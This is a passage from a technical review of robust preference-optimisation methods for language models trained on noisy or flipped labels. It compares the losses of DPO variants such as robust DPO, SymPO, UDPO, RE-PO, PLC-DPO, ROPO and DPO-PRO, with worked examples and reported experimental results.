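Under DPO the two values differ by exactly 1, and the variance is ε(1 − ε). The correction raises the variance from 0.16 to 0.44 at ε = 0.2, and from 0.24 to 6 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.4 and z = 0, correct and wrong labels each have a weight of 2.5, but in opposite directions. They mostly cancel, leaving an average weight of 0.5 in the correct direction. This cancellation is why noise multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)².

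Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that robust DPO moves the policy further in the wrong direction on a flipped pair than DPO does. They also show that the variance of the loss stays bounded, but only for the loss before it is divided by 1 − 2ε. Leaving out the division shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not improve.

The other drawback appears on pairs that the policy has already learned. DPO's weight fades to zero as the margin grows, whereas robust DPO's never falls below c, so the loss ℓ(z) − cz has no lower bound. If a pair has many independent labels, the ones that favour the other output keep the margin from growing without limit. If it has only one label, there is no opposing label to do this, and a policy large enough to memorise the pair can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin forever. Chowdhury and colleagues' error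 bound excludes this case by assuming that the policy's parameters stay within a fixed radius. In practice, a trainer has to prevent it by stopping early or adding some other restraint.

### Symmetric losses

The correction above needs a value for ε. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid this with losses that satisfy

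ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for some constant K and every z. One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = σ(−z). Another is the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat elsewhere. Symmetric preference optimisation (SymPO) simply puts the DPO margin into a loss of this kind.

Averaged over uniform flips, the loss on a pair becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

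With a symmetric loss, flipping labels with probability ε below one half multiplies the expected loss by 1 − 2ε, which is positive, and adds a constant. Neither change affects which of two policies has the lower expected loss, so the minimiser stays the same. A symmetric loss gives a pair the same update weight whether its label is correct or flipped, so a wrong label changes the policy as strongly as a correct one, but in the opposite direction. Flips therefore multiply the average update by 1 − 2ε, which shrinks it without reversing it. Like the proof for robust DPO, this result concerns averages over unlimited data, and Nishimori and colleagues say that their guarantee does not fully extend to finite samples.

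Under a symmetric loss, the policy learns little from pairs it badly misorders. At z = −4, the sigmoid loss gives a pair a weight of σ(z)σ(−z) = 0.018, while DPO gives it 0.98. The small weight helps if the label is wrong, because the policy hardly moves. But if the policy is wrong, it learns from the label about 55 times more slowly than under DPO, and under the ramp loss it learns nothing from that pair.

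A symmetric loss also discards the strength of a preference. The average push under the sigmoid loss is (2q − 1)σ(z)σ(−z), which is positive at every margin whenever q exceeds one half, so the margin grows without limit whether the preference is 51% or 99%. Under DPO, the 27 judgements in favour of answer B would hold the wine-stain margin at 1, whereas the sigmoid loss would eventually put all the probability on A, whatever β was. In practice, the sigmoid loss's gradient weights become so small that training ends long before then, so the margins depend partly on the length of training.

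Nishimori and colleagues prove that the learned rewards rank the answers correctly, and that a policy trained on correctly ranked rewards has a higher expected reward than the reference policy. They acknowledge that the sizes of the rewards are lost. Improving on the reference policy is a weak guarantee, and a trainer who wants β to balance reward against distance from the reference policy needs the sizes.

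Their claim to cover asymmetric noise also needs a qualification. Suppose annotators flip labels favouring the first-listed answer at one rate and labels favouring the second at another. Nishimori and colleagues argue that the two rates amount to a single average rate, because swapping the answers along with the label leaves the loss unchanged. This works for position bias when the order of the answers is random, but not for their own motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. That bias favours the same answer in either position. If fair judges would choose GPT-4's answer 45% of the time and annotators flip 40% of the verdicts against it, the share of labels favouring it is 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.67. A policy trained on those labels will learn the wrong order, whether or not the loss is symmetric.

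### Building flips into the likelihood

A more traditional statistical approach is to model the recorded labels directly. If a fair label favours an output with probability σ(z), a recorded label favours it with probability (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z), and the trainer can minimise the negative logarithm of that. With plenty of labels, the minimum is at σ(z) = p, because the predicted share matches q only there. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down this loss but set it aside as biased, because its average over flips is not the clean DPO loss. That bias changes the loss's values but does not move its minimum.

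Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, arrive at the same loss by another route, up to an additive constant, and call it unbiased direct preference optimisation (UDPO):

−log[ (e^z + a) / (e^z + 1) ], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

They apply the same formula to reward models. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) traces the likelihood to 1988 work by the statistician Copas and notes that the conservative loss is an upper bound on it.

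The update weight has a helpful interpretation. It equals

e^z/(e^z + a) − σ(z),

and the first term is the probability that the recorded label is right, given ε and the policy's current margin. UDPO therefore works like DPO with a soft label that changes as the policy learns. A label that contradicts a confident policy probably resulted from a flip, so it has little effect. The weight is largest for pairs that the policy slightly misorders, at z = ½ log a, where it is 0.33 for ε = 0.2 and only 0.10 for ε = 0.4. Wang and colleagues also test a version, α-UDPO, that divides the loss by this maximum so that trainers don't have to raise the learning rate.

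UDPO's loss never falls below zero, so it gives no lasting reward for widening a memorised margin. However, unlike robust DPO, it does not exactly match clean DPO. UDPO and clean DPO have the same ideal margins, but a policy that cannot reach all of them will settle on a different compromise under each loss. Like the sigmoid loss, UDPO also gives less weight to the labels that would correct a policy when that policy is confidently wrong.

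The table gives the weights for ε = 0.2, with z measured in favour of the recorded winner.

| Loss | Update weight | z = −4 | z = 0 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−z) | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 |
| Conservative DPO | σ(−z) − ε | 0.782 | 0.300 | −0.182 |
| Robust DPO | σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.315 | 0.833 | 0.351 |
| Sigmoid (SymPO) | σ(z)σ(−z) | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.018 |
| Ramp (SymPO) | ½ between −1 and 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
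| UDPO | e^z/(e^z + a) − σ(z) | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.013 |

Training starts in the middle column, where the losses differ only in step size, and an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales its steps, largely removes that difference. The losses behave differently only after the margins have grown, so a short training run, or one with a very small β, should show little difference between them.

### The first tests of robust DPO

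Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review experiment suits robust DPO unusually well. They kept only pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1, so the true preference was certain, and they flipped labels uniformly at a known rate of 0.4. They sampled four reviews for each opening, so a review could appear in several comparisons and some of the flips could cancel out. The table gives the mean sentiment score of reviews from the trained policies, where 1 is the most positive. The DPO policies and the PPO reward model each trained for 1,000 steps.

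| Training method | Clean labels | 40% flipped, no correction | 40% flipped, conservative | 40% flipped, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Robust DPO scored 0.99 at every checkpoint from step 200 onwards, while DPO's score dipped mid-training. The published spreads measure variation across individual reviews, not across repeated training runs. DPO's spread is 0.32 around a mean of 0.88, about what we would see if one review in eight were thoroughly negative and the rest thoroughly positive.

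Smoothing hurt DPO but helped PPO, and the weights don't explain the difference. It may be chance, since there is no measure of how much runs vary. The test was also too short to show what happens because robust DPO's loss has no lower bound, as 1,000 steps of 16 pairs make only 1.6 passes through the 10,000 training pairs.

The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless data with no added flips. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much each method improved on the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen replies. With Llama-2-7b as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement was 45.8% for DPO, 39.2% for conservative DPO and 51.2% for robust DPO. The methods ranked in the same order with GPT-2 Large as the policy and a Llama-2 chat model as the judge (22.2%, 18.3% and 24.3%).

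These differences look sizeable, but the comparison somewhat favours robust DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε for robust DPO, picked 0.1 by its accuracy on held-out labels, and used the same value for conservative DPO without tuning it separately. That value is low, since most estimates put the share of wrong labels in this dataset at 25% or more. Either many of the apparently wrong labels reflect genuine minority preferences, or a larger ε destabilised training enough to cancel its benefit.

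### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Luo and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of DPO with its two simple corrections. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, gave both corrections the true flip rate, and repeated every run with three seeds. A separate reward model compared each policy's answers with those of a DPO policy trained on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means the flipped labels did no damage.

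| Flip rate | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 |

The standard deviation across the three seeds was at most 1.8 points, so the two-point gap between DPO and conservative DPO at 10% flips is the only one that could easily be chance. Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, as expected from the double shrinkage. Robust DPO reversed nearly all the damage at 10% flips but only about a third of it at 30%, even though it had the right ε, so removing the bias is evidently not enough with finite data. After a single epoch, the results for the three losses were within about a point of one another, as expected while the margins are still small.

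Wang and colleagues tested more models and datasets, training Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on Anthropic's helpfulness data and on Reddit TL;DR. They flipped 0, 20 or 40% of the labels, on top of any noise already in the data. GPT-5 then compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting model. Averaging their win rates over the two models and two datasets gives the following.

| Loss | No added flips | 40% added flips |
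|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7 | 59.7 |
| Conservative DPO | 73.7 | 59.8 |
| IPO | 81.5 | 69.9 |
| Robust DPO | 84.3 | 75.0 |
| UDPO | 86.3 | 76.8 |

With the flips, DPO dropped about 17 points, and robust DPO and UDPO each dropped between 9 and 10. UDPO already leads robust DPO without added flips, and the lead doesn't widen with them, so it is weak evidence that UDPO tolerates flips better. Both methods' leads over DPO may also partly reflect unsuitable settings for DPO. With Llama-3.2-3B on unflipped TL;DR data, DPO won 72.2% of comparisons, while robust DPO, UDPO and IPO each won about 86%. IPO doesn't correct for flips, so noise correction is unlikely to explain the whole 14-point gap.

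On UltraFeedback, with models of 8 billion parameters and no added flips, robust DPO beat DPO by 72.1 to 65.4 on Llama-3.1 and by 58.3 to 56.3 on Qwen-3. UDPO beat both methods, scoring 74.3 on Llama-3.1 and 60.6 on Qwen-3. The results were less favorable to the robust correction when Wang and colleagues applied it to reward models and had each one choose the best of 20 answers from the starting model. On UltraFeedback, the robust version raised Qwen-3-8B from 54.3% to 63.9% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B from 68.9% to 63.6%. The likelihood-based version improved both, raising Qwen to 64.6% and Llama to 72.5%. The tables don't show how much results varied between runs.

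The most informative experiment on symmetric losses uses pictures of handwritten digits. Nishimori and colleagues generated Bradley–Terry preferences for the larger digit, flipped some of them, and trained a small reward network for 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs with one label each. The table shows how often the network picked the larger digit in new pairs. It includes the unhinged loss, 1 − z, which is symmetric but gives pairs the same weight at every margin.

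| Loss | No flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (as in DPO) | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |

The sigmoid and ramp losses give vanishing weight to badly misordered pairs, which keeps the network from memorising the wrong labels. This probably explains most of their advantage over 100 epochs of training. Invariance alone doesn't explain it, because the proof also covers the unhinged loss, which barely beats the logistic loss at 20% flips and does far worse on clean labels. Bias in the logistic loss doesn't explain it either, since its ideal margins keep the right sign under uniform flips.

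The gains on language models were smaller. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B for one epoch on 20,000 pairs. With 40% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss had a higher win rate than DPO on both Anthropic's data (82.1% against 79.6%) and UltraFeedback (60.7% against 55.5%). Without flips, it already led by 1.3 and 3.0 points, respectively. The ten random seeds varied the generated answers but not the training.

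The SymPO paper found robust DPO no better than DPO, but that result can't count against robust DPO until somebody checks the code. The paper's formula for robust DPO adds the loss on the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which turns it into conservative DPO with a larger step. Its formula for conservative DPO has the coefficients swapped, which would have trained the policy backwards, and that plainly didn't happen. Both errors may only be misprints. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), claims more cautiously that SymPO is "competitive or higher" than existing robust methods when noise is high.

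### Could a smaller β do the same job?

Luo and colleagues also fitted linear preference models to simulated data with known parameters. Random flips made the direction of the estimate, which determines how the model ranks answers, less accurate without biasing it. The average angle between the estimated and true parameters was 0.150 radians for a fit to the correct labels and 0.383 for DPO on the flipped ones. The other methods barely changed this, with angles between 0.374 and 0.391. Robust DPO and the exact likelihood did correct the size of the estimate, which the flips had shrunk. At a flip rate of 0.2, the relative error (the distance from the true parameters, divided by their size) was 0.56 for DPO, 0.61 for conservative DPO, 0.30 for robust DPO and 0.29 for the exact likelihood. The unbiased direction depends on symmetrically distributed features. When the features were skewed and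 one of them influenced which labels were flipped, DPO's direction was biased too.

Since flips act roughly like a stronger KL penalty, a trainer can undo part of the shrinkage by lowering β, without a new loss. On the wine-stain pair, lowering β from 1 to 0.57 would exactly cancel the effect of 20% flips. Luo and colleagues and Nishimori and colleagues each kept β fixed for all methods in their language-model tests. Some of the reported gains may therefore come from the policy moving further from the reference, which a trainer could also have achieved by lowering β.

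### When the guess for ε is wrong

Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset. Suppose annotators flip at rate ε and the trainer assumes ε̂. Robust DPO and UDPO then have the same ideal margin, given by

σ(z) = ½ + (q − ½)/(1 − 2ε̂),

and conservative DPO multiplies q − ½ by 1 − 2ε̂ instead of dividing. The table shows where the wine-stain margin settles when the true flip rate is 0.2 and the right answer is 1.

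| Assumed ε̂ | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO and UDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 1.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | no finite value |

If the estimated flip rate ε̂ is too low, some of the shrinkage remains, but the result is never worse than plain DPO. If it is too high, the correction exaggerates every preference, and once q reaches 1 − ε̂ the formula gives a probability of 1 or more, which no finite margin can produce. At ε̂ = 0.3, this happens for any pair on which at least 70% of the recorded labels agree.

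Wang and colleagues argue that guessing too high is harmless for UDPO, because the loss still has the right optimum as long as ε̂ is at least the true rate. But they assume in the proof that the true preference is always certain, so the correct margin is infinite and can't be overshot. When preferences are stochastic, a high guess can inflate the margin. With clean labels and ε̂ = 0.2, UDPO would push the wine-stain margin from 1 to 2.04, because it would treat a good part of the minority vote as error. In their experiments on Anthropic's data, α-UDPO performed best with larger values of a, whereas plain UDPO was more sensitive to the choice. This doesn't show that the margins were accurate, since a judge who scores win rates may well reward exaggerated preferences.

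UDPO fails less severely than robust DPO when the assumed flip rate is too high. Both have an infinite target margin on the affected pairs, but UDPO's weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows, while robust DPO's does not. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with no flips, DPO had a relative error of 0.16. The methods that assumed some flips had larger errors, at 0.24 for conservative DPO, 0.31 for the exact likelihood and 0.45 for robust DPO. Tuning used clean validation labels, which a trainer with a noisy dataset seldom has.

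Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε̂ by accuracy on held-out pairs, which cannot directly reveal exaggerated margins because it depends only on each margin's sign. The likelihood of held-out labels under the flip model is a better guide because it also depends on the margin's size, but it relies mainly on obvious pairs. If the data contain few such pairs, many values of ε̂ will fit about equally well, and with robust DPO it is safer to guess low.

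## What can be done when some labels are less reliable than others?

A single flip rate ε averages over pairs and annotators that may differ greatly in reliability. Almost anyone can tell a working recipe from a rude refusal, but few can tell which of two long proofs contains the mistake, and some annotators check more carefully than others. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reports that the human votes in MultiPref were unanimous on 4,413 pairs and divergent on 4,774, while most annotators saw a tie on another 1,274. Disagreement doesn't prove error, but one value of ε is unlikely to suit all three groups.

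Correcting every pair by the average flip rate can do more harm than good. Suppose two pairs each have a reward difference of 1, and annotators flip no labels on the first and 40% on the second. If the trainer assumes a 20% flip rate for both, robust DPO or UDPO will, given plenty of labels, produce margins of 2.04 and 0.31. Plain DPO would produce 1 and 0.19. The correction barely helps the noisy pair and doubles the margin on the clean pair, which was already correct.

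### A separate flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues, whose flip model predicts a rate ε_x for each pair from features such as the answers' lengths, cite earlier work for the idea that long or hard-to-read answers attract more mistakes, and do not measure it themselves. Their training method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), puts the predicted rate into the likelihood of the recorded label:

−log[ (1 − ε_x)σ(z) + ε_xσ(−z) ].

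This is the UDPO loss with a separate ε_x for each pair, which also replaces ε in the update weight. For a pair with a margin of 1, the weight is 0.27 at ε_x = 0, as in DPO, and 0.07 at ε_x = 0.4. At ε_x = 0.5 the weight is zero, so the pair has no effect on the update. At ε_x = 0.8 it is −0.33, so the policy trains on the reversed label.

The same loss trains the flip model. When the policy disagrees with a label, a higher predicted flip rate ε_x makes that label more probable, so training on the label raises ε_x for pairs with similar features. After a warm-up that fits the flip model to what the policy has learned early on, training alternates between a few batches for the flip model and a few for the policy.

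The labels on one kind of pair aren't enough to determine its flip rate. If a share of 0.7 of the labels favors one response, the true preference could equally be 0.7 with no flips or 0.3 with every label flipped. Only what the policy has learned from other pairs can distinguish the two. Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO finds the clean optimum if the flip model is right, and that the flip model converges quickly if the policy's preferences are right. Neither result covers the case where the trainer must learn both.

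In the FA-DPO paper's tests, with 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters trained with FA-DPO ordered 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, against 51.9% for DPO and 54.1% for the best rival. The gap in win rate for generated answers was smaller, at 69.8% against 67.3% for the best rival. On Mistral-7B, the win-rate gap was wider, at 59.0% against 45.0%.

The flips suited FA-DPO, though, because Xu and colleagues generated them with a logistic model on the same kinds of features and reversed every pair whose predicted flip rate exceeded 0.8. The errors are therefore close to a fixed rule, which a second logistic model can learn even though they limited it to the length features. FA-DPO could not predict accidental clicks, which follow no such rule.

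### Weighing a label against the policy

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, start from the annotator instead. Annotator k has a reliability η_k, the probability that a label from k is right, which is one minus that person's flip rate. Training then alternates between judging the labels and updating the policy, a technique that statisticians call expectation–maximisation. The judging step computes the probability w that a label is right, given its annotator and the policy's current margin:

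w = η_kσ(z) / [ η_kσ(z) + (1 − η_k)σ(−z) ].

If an annotator with η = 0.9 prefers one answer and the policy favours the other by a margin of 3, the recorded winner's margin is z = −3 and σ(z) = 0.047. The weight on the label being right is 0.9 × 0.047 = 0.043, and the weight on it being wrong is 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.095, so w = 0.043/(0.043 + 0.095) = 0.31. For the same label, w would be 0.83 for an annotator with η = 0.99 and 0.07 for one with η = 0.6.

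The policy then trains on w as a soft label, as in UDPO, with an update weight of w − σ(z). Here that weight is 0.26, whereas DPO's would be 0.95. FA-DPO gives the label the same weight when its flip rate ε_x equals 1 − η_k. If the annotator is reliable, with η_k above one half, w is larger than σ(z), which means the policy favours the opposite answer more strongly than w justifies. The weight is therefore positive, and even a low w doesn't reverse the update toward the opposite preference, although Cao and colleagues describe it as doing so.

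Finally, η_k moves toward the average w of that annotator's labels. If the policy agrees with three labels by a margin of 3 and disagrees with a fourth by the same margin, the average is 0.82. Cao and colleagues move η_k a tenth of the way to the average with each batch, so here it falls from 0.90 to 0.89. They prove that repeated updates recover every annotator's true reliability, provided the policy's preferences already match the true ones.

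Most of Cao and colleagues' evidence doesn't test separate reliabilities, because the main datasets have no annotator identities. RE-PO therefore learned a single η for everyone, which makes its DPO version equivalent to UDPO with a learned flip rate. On Mistral-7B this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with a language model as judge, from 28.5% to 35.5%. The gain shrank from 7 points to less than 3 when η started at 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9. On MultiPref, where RE-PO could track 227 annotators, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama-3-8B. Cao and colleagues compared these runs only with plain DPO, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from telling annotators apart.

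### Reversing a label or calling a tie

A choice between "right" and "flipped" forces a direction onto pairs that have none. Cho and colleagues add a third possibility in posterior label correction DPO (PLC-DPO), which divides each pair between a clean, a flip and a tie state. They first standardise the margin, u = (z − m)/s, where m and s are the running mean and standard deviation of recent margins. In the simplest setting, the three states get weights proportional to

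e^u for clean, e^(−u) for flip and e^(−|u|) for a tie.

Two temperatures set how sharply the weights respond to u, and the starting weights can favour one state. The clean state uses the DPO loss, the flip state uses the DPO loss with the label reversed, and the tie state uses log(1 + e^|z|), which pulls the margin toward zero. Training uses plain DPO for roughly the first 7% of steps. After that, the more one state dominates for a pair, the more the corrected loss replaces plain DPO on that pair.

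Suppose recent margins have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The label from the RE-PO example, with z = −3, then has u = −2, and the weights are 0.02 for clean, 0.96 for flip and 0.02 for a tie. The policy already agrees with the reversed label, so training on it hardly changes the policy. Nearly all the effect comes from giving the original label so little weight.

Standardising the margins can give a pair a high flip weight even when the policy agrees with its label. If margins have grown to an average of 3, a pair with z = 0.5 has u = −1.25 and a flip weight of 0.86, so the reversed label strongly affects the update. A starting weight in favour of the clean state would reduce this effect, but the flip weights in Cho and colleagues' runs do look too high to be read as the share of wrong labels. With 5% of labels artificially flipped, the flip state took 27% of the total weight,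 and with 30% flipped it took 47%. Cho and colleagues say that the weights are used to choose a training action, not to certify labels.

PLC-DPO's tie state helped when 30% of UltraFeedback pairs were replaced with pairs whose answers had equal scores. PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data, while RE-PO won 51.6%. The tie weight only weakly tracked human votes in MultiPref, averaging 0.081 for unanimous pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

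### Suppressing and dropping suspect pairs

A trainer can also give suspect pairs less influence without deciding what the right label was. Robust preference optimisation (ROPO), which Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, propose, combines a gentler loss with a filter. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

−log σ(z) + ασ(−z),

which is DPO's loss plus α times the sigmoid loss that SymPO uses. With their usual α = 14, a pair at z = −4 has 31% of the weight that it would have at z = 0. Under DPO it would have nearly twice that starting weight. ROPO's weight never falls below a quarter of the starting value, however, so a confidently wrong policy can still learn from a correct label.

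After a round of training, ROPO drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and trains again on the rest. The ROPO and DPO losses both fall steadily as z rises, so ranking pairs by either loss would drop the same ones for a given policy, but training with each loss produces a different policy. When Liang and colleagues flipped labels in TL;DR, flipped pairs made up 60% of the highest-loss 20% under ROPO and about 34% under DPO.

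To replace the dropped pairs, ROPO samples new answers to the same prompts. It treats the original answers as better than the new ones and adds the pair with the lowest loss. A low loss means that the policy already ranks the two answers that way, so training on these pairs probably changes it little. Liang and colleagues tested the components one at a time on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B. The table shows win rates against an older OpenAI model.

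| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| New loss | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| New loss and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| New loss, filter and new answers | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

Liang and colleagues call the filter the most effective part, but with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss added 3.7 points and the filter a further 1.7. Every label was equally likely to be flipped, so no pair was less reliable than another. In *ROPO*, a later version, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) add four more practical kinds of noise and report that the method's lead grows with the noise rate. In *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) also drop the hardest and most ambiguous pairs, arguing that these can dominate the gradient when the reference policy is poor.

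### Training for the worst case

The methods so far all try to work out which labels are wrong. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, only assume that the recorded share q may be somewhat off. Their method, DPO-PRO, replaces q with the value p̂ that gives the policy the highest loss, subject to

(p̂ − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q).

The number ρ sets how far p̂ can be from q. The loss is linear in p̂, so the worst case is at one end of the allowed range. It is q − √(ρq(1 − q)) if the policy favours the first output and q + √(ρq(1 − q)) if it favours the second, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. Finding the worst case takes almost no extra computing.

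On the wine-stain pair, with q = 0.73 and ρ = 0.1, the allowed error is 0.14. A policy that favours answer A therefore trains toward a preference of 0.59, and its margin settles at 0.37 instead of 1. For any q between 0.35 and 0.65, the worst case pushes the margin back toward zero from either side, so DPO-PRO treats close votes as ties. It does not correct for flips. Like conservative DPO, it further shrinks margins that flips have already shrunk.

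DPO-PRO needs a preference probability, q, from vote shares or a judge's probabilities. With a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the allowed error is zero and the method reduces to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first, but then every pair gets the same allowed error.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, 2025) presents Dr. DPO, which optimizes for the worst case over pairs and uses a parameter β′ to set how far to trust them. Kim and colleagues object that methods of this type guard against shifts in the prompts and answers as well as in the preferences. Training can then become too cautious because it accounts for prompts and answers that hardly ever occur.

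### How the methods compare

Cho and colleagues tested four of these methods, each with one fixed setting, on four datasets, using up to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters per dataset. An open reward model compared each model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the same data, and a score of 50 means the method did no better than DPO. HH-Golden uses prompts from Anthropic's data with improved preferred answers, and Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k are fairly clean.

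| Method | All 57 tests | HH-Golden | UltraFeedback | ORPO-mix-40k | Nectar-60k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.5 | 74.3 | 60.7 | 50.2 | 50.6 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.3 | 52.7 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| RE-PO | 49.2 | 50.4 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 49.9 |
| ROPO | 46.7 | 39.0 | 59.6 | 48.9 | 34.6 |

RE-PO's earlier gains disappeared in this comparison. That may reflect its sensitivity to settings, since the people running the comparison had designed a rival method. PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO on UltraFeedback is within the variation between runs. Over three seeds, PLC-DPO scored higher than ROPO on AlpacaEval 2 (59.4 against 58.1) but lower on UltraFeedback's own prompts (54.8 against 55.8). A method labelled rDPO came second overall, with 55.5, but Cho and colleagues cite work on separating length from quality as its source, so the score may not be a result for robust DPO.

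On Nectar-60k, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with ROPO scored 26 over three benchmarks when the labels were clean and 69 when 30% of them were flipped. With PLC-DPO, the score rose from 50 to 72. Part of each rise comes from DPO getting worse, but distrusting the labels, which helps when they are noisy, clearly hurt performance when they were clean.

### When the policy is wrong and the label is right

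FA-DPO, RE-PO, PLC-DPO and ROPO all treat a label's disagreement with the current policy as evidence that the label is wrong. They therefore cannot distinguish a flipped label from a correct one that contradicts a confident mistake by the policy, even though the policy would learn most from that correct label.

In RE-PO, a policy's errors can cause correct labels to be discounted, which makes the errors worse. Suppose the policy favours confident but wrong medical answers by a margin of 3, and one annotator, a doctor, corrects it every time. At η = 0.9, each of the doctor's labels has w = 0.31. If η then drops to the average w, also 0.31, the next round gives w = 0.02 and an update weight of −0.03, so the doctor's labels push the policy toward the wrong answers. Updating η slowly gives the early labels time to correct the policy first, and the outcome depends on whether the policy or η changes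 faster. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO might fail if the starting model were badly misaligned, though they did not see this with the instruction-tuned models they used.

With DPO-PRO, by contrast, if the policy favours answer B on the wine-stain pair, the worst case is a preference of 0.87 for A, so labels that contradict the policy gain influence.

The experiments suggest that judging labels too early hurts performance. PLC-DPO averaged 59.0 on four benchmarks with its warm-up and confidence gate, and 48.9 without them, slightly worse than DPO. With 20% of HH-Golden labels flipped, FA-DPO's accuracy was 97–99% with its warm-up and 77–85% without it.

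Later judgements are better, but many are still wrong. ROPO would drop a fifth of the pairs, and about 40% of those had not been flipped. In PLC-DPO, with 20% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. Since the others are four times as numerous, they received over 60% of the total flip weight. Some of them surely had wrong labels to begin with, because rankings from an independent reward model contradicted 23% of the labels in a sample where none had been flipped.

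Extending PLC-DPO's warm-up from 7% to 30% of training raised its average score from 71.0 to 73.6. However, the policy can only learn from a warm-up what most labels of a given kind support, and a very long warm-up gives it time to memorise the wrong labels.

### What caution costs on clean data

Kim and colleagues measured this effect by training a Phi-3 model with about 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the true preferences, and they mixed in reversed preferences at a rate of 0, 0.3 or 0.6. The table gives the average reward of the trained model's answers.

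| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| Dr. DPO | 898 | 754 | 419 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 913 | 695 | 500 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 781 | 656 | 499 |

Raising DPO-PRO's ρ from 0.008 to 0.1 lowered the reward from 924 to 781 when no labels were flipped, but raised it from 447 to 499 at the highest flip rate. A small ρ doesn't necessarily hurt performance on clean labels, since the two lowest settings beat DPO there. But with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO and Dr. DPO both did better than every version of DPO-PRO on clean labels.

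The last column is a strange test of robustness because, at a flip rate of 0.6, the recorded preferences are wrong more often than right, so any method that learns less from them will look good. The 30% column is closer to real data, and there both DPO and Dr. DPO beat all three versions of DPO-PRO, although Kim and colleagues state that their method won at every noise level.

A second task, writing reward functions for a maternal health phone service, gave the opposite result. On clean labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. Robustness can explain a small loss when labels get worse, but not DPO-PRO's 29-point gain, so chance probably had a large effect on these results.

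### Cleaning the data before training

A trainer can use other models to judge the labels before training, rather than relying on the policy to do it. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 such methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four preference datasets with each method, trained Llama-3-8B on the results with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and scored its answers with a reward model not used for cleaning.

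The best method scored both answers in each pair with six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half of them gave the rejected answer a higher score. The table gives the average reward for this method and some alternatives.

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
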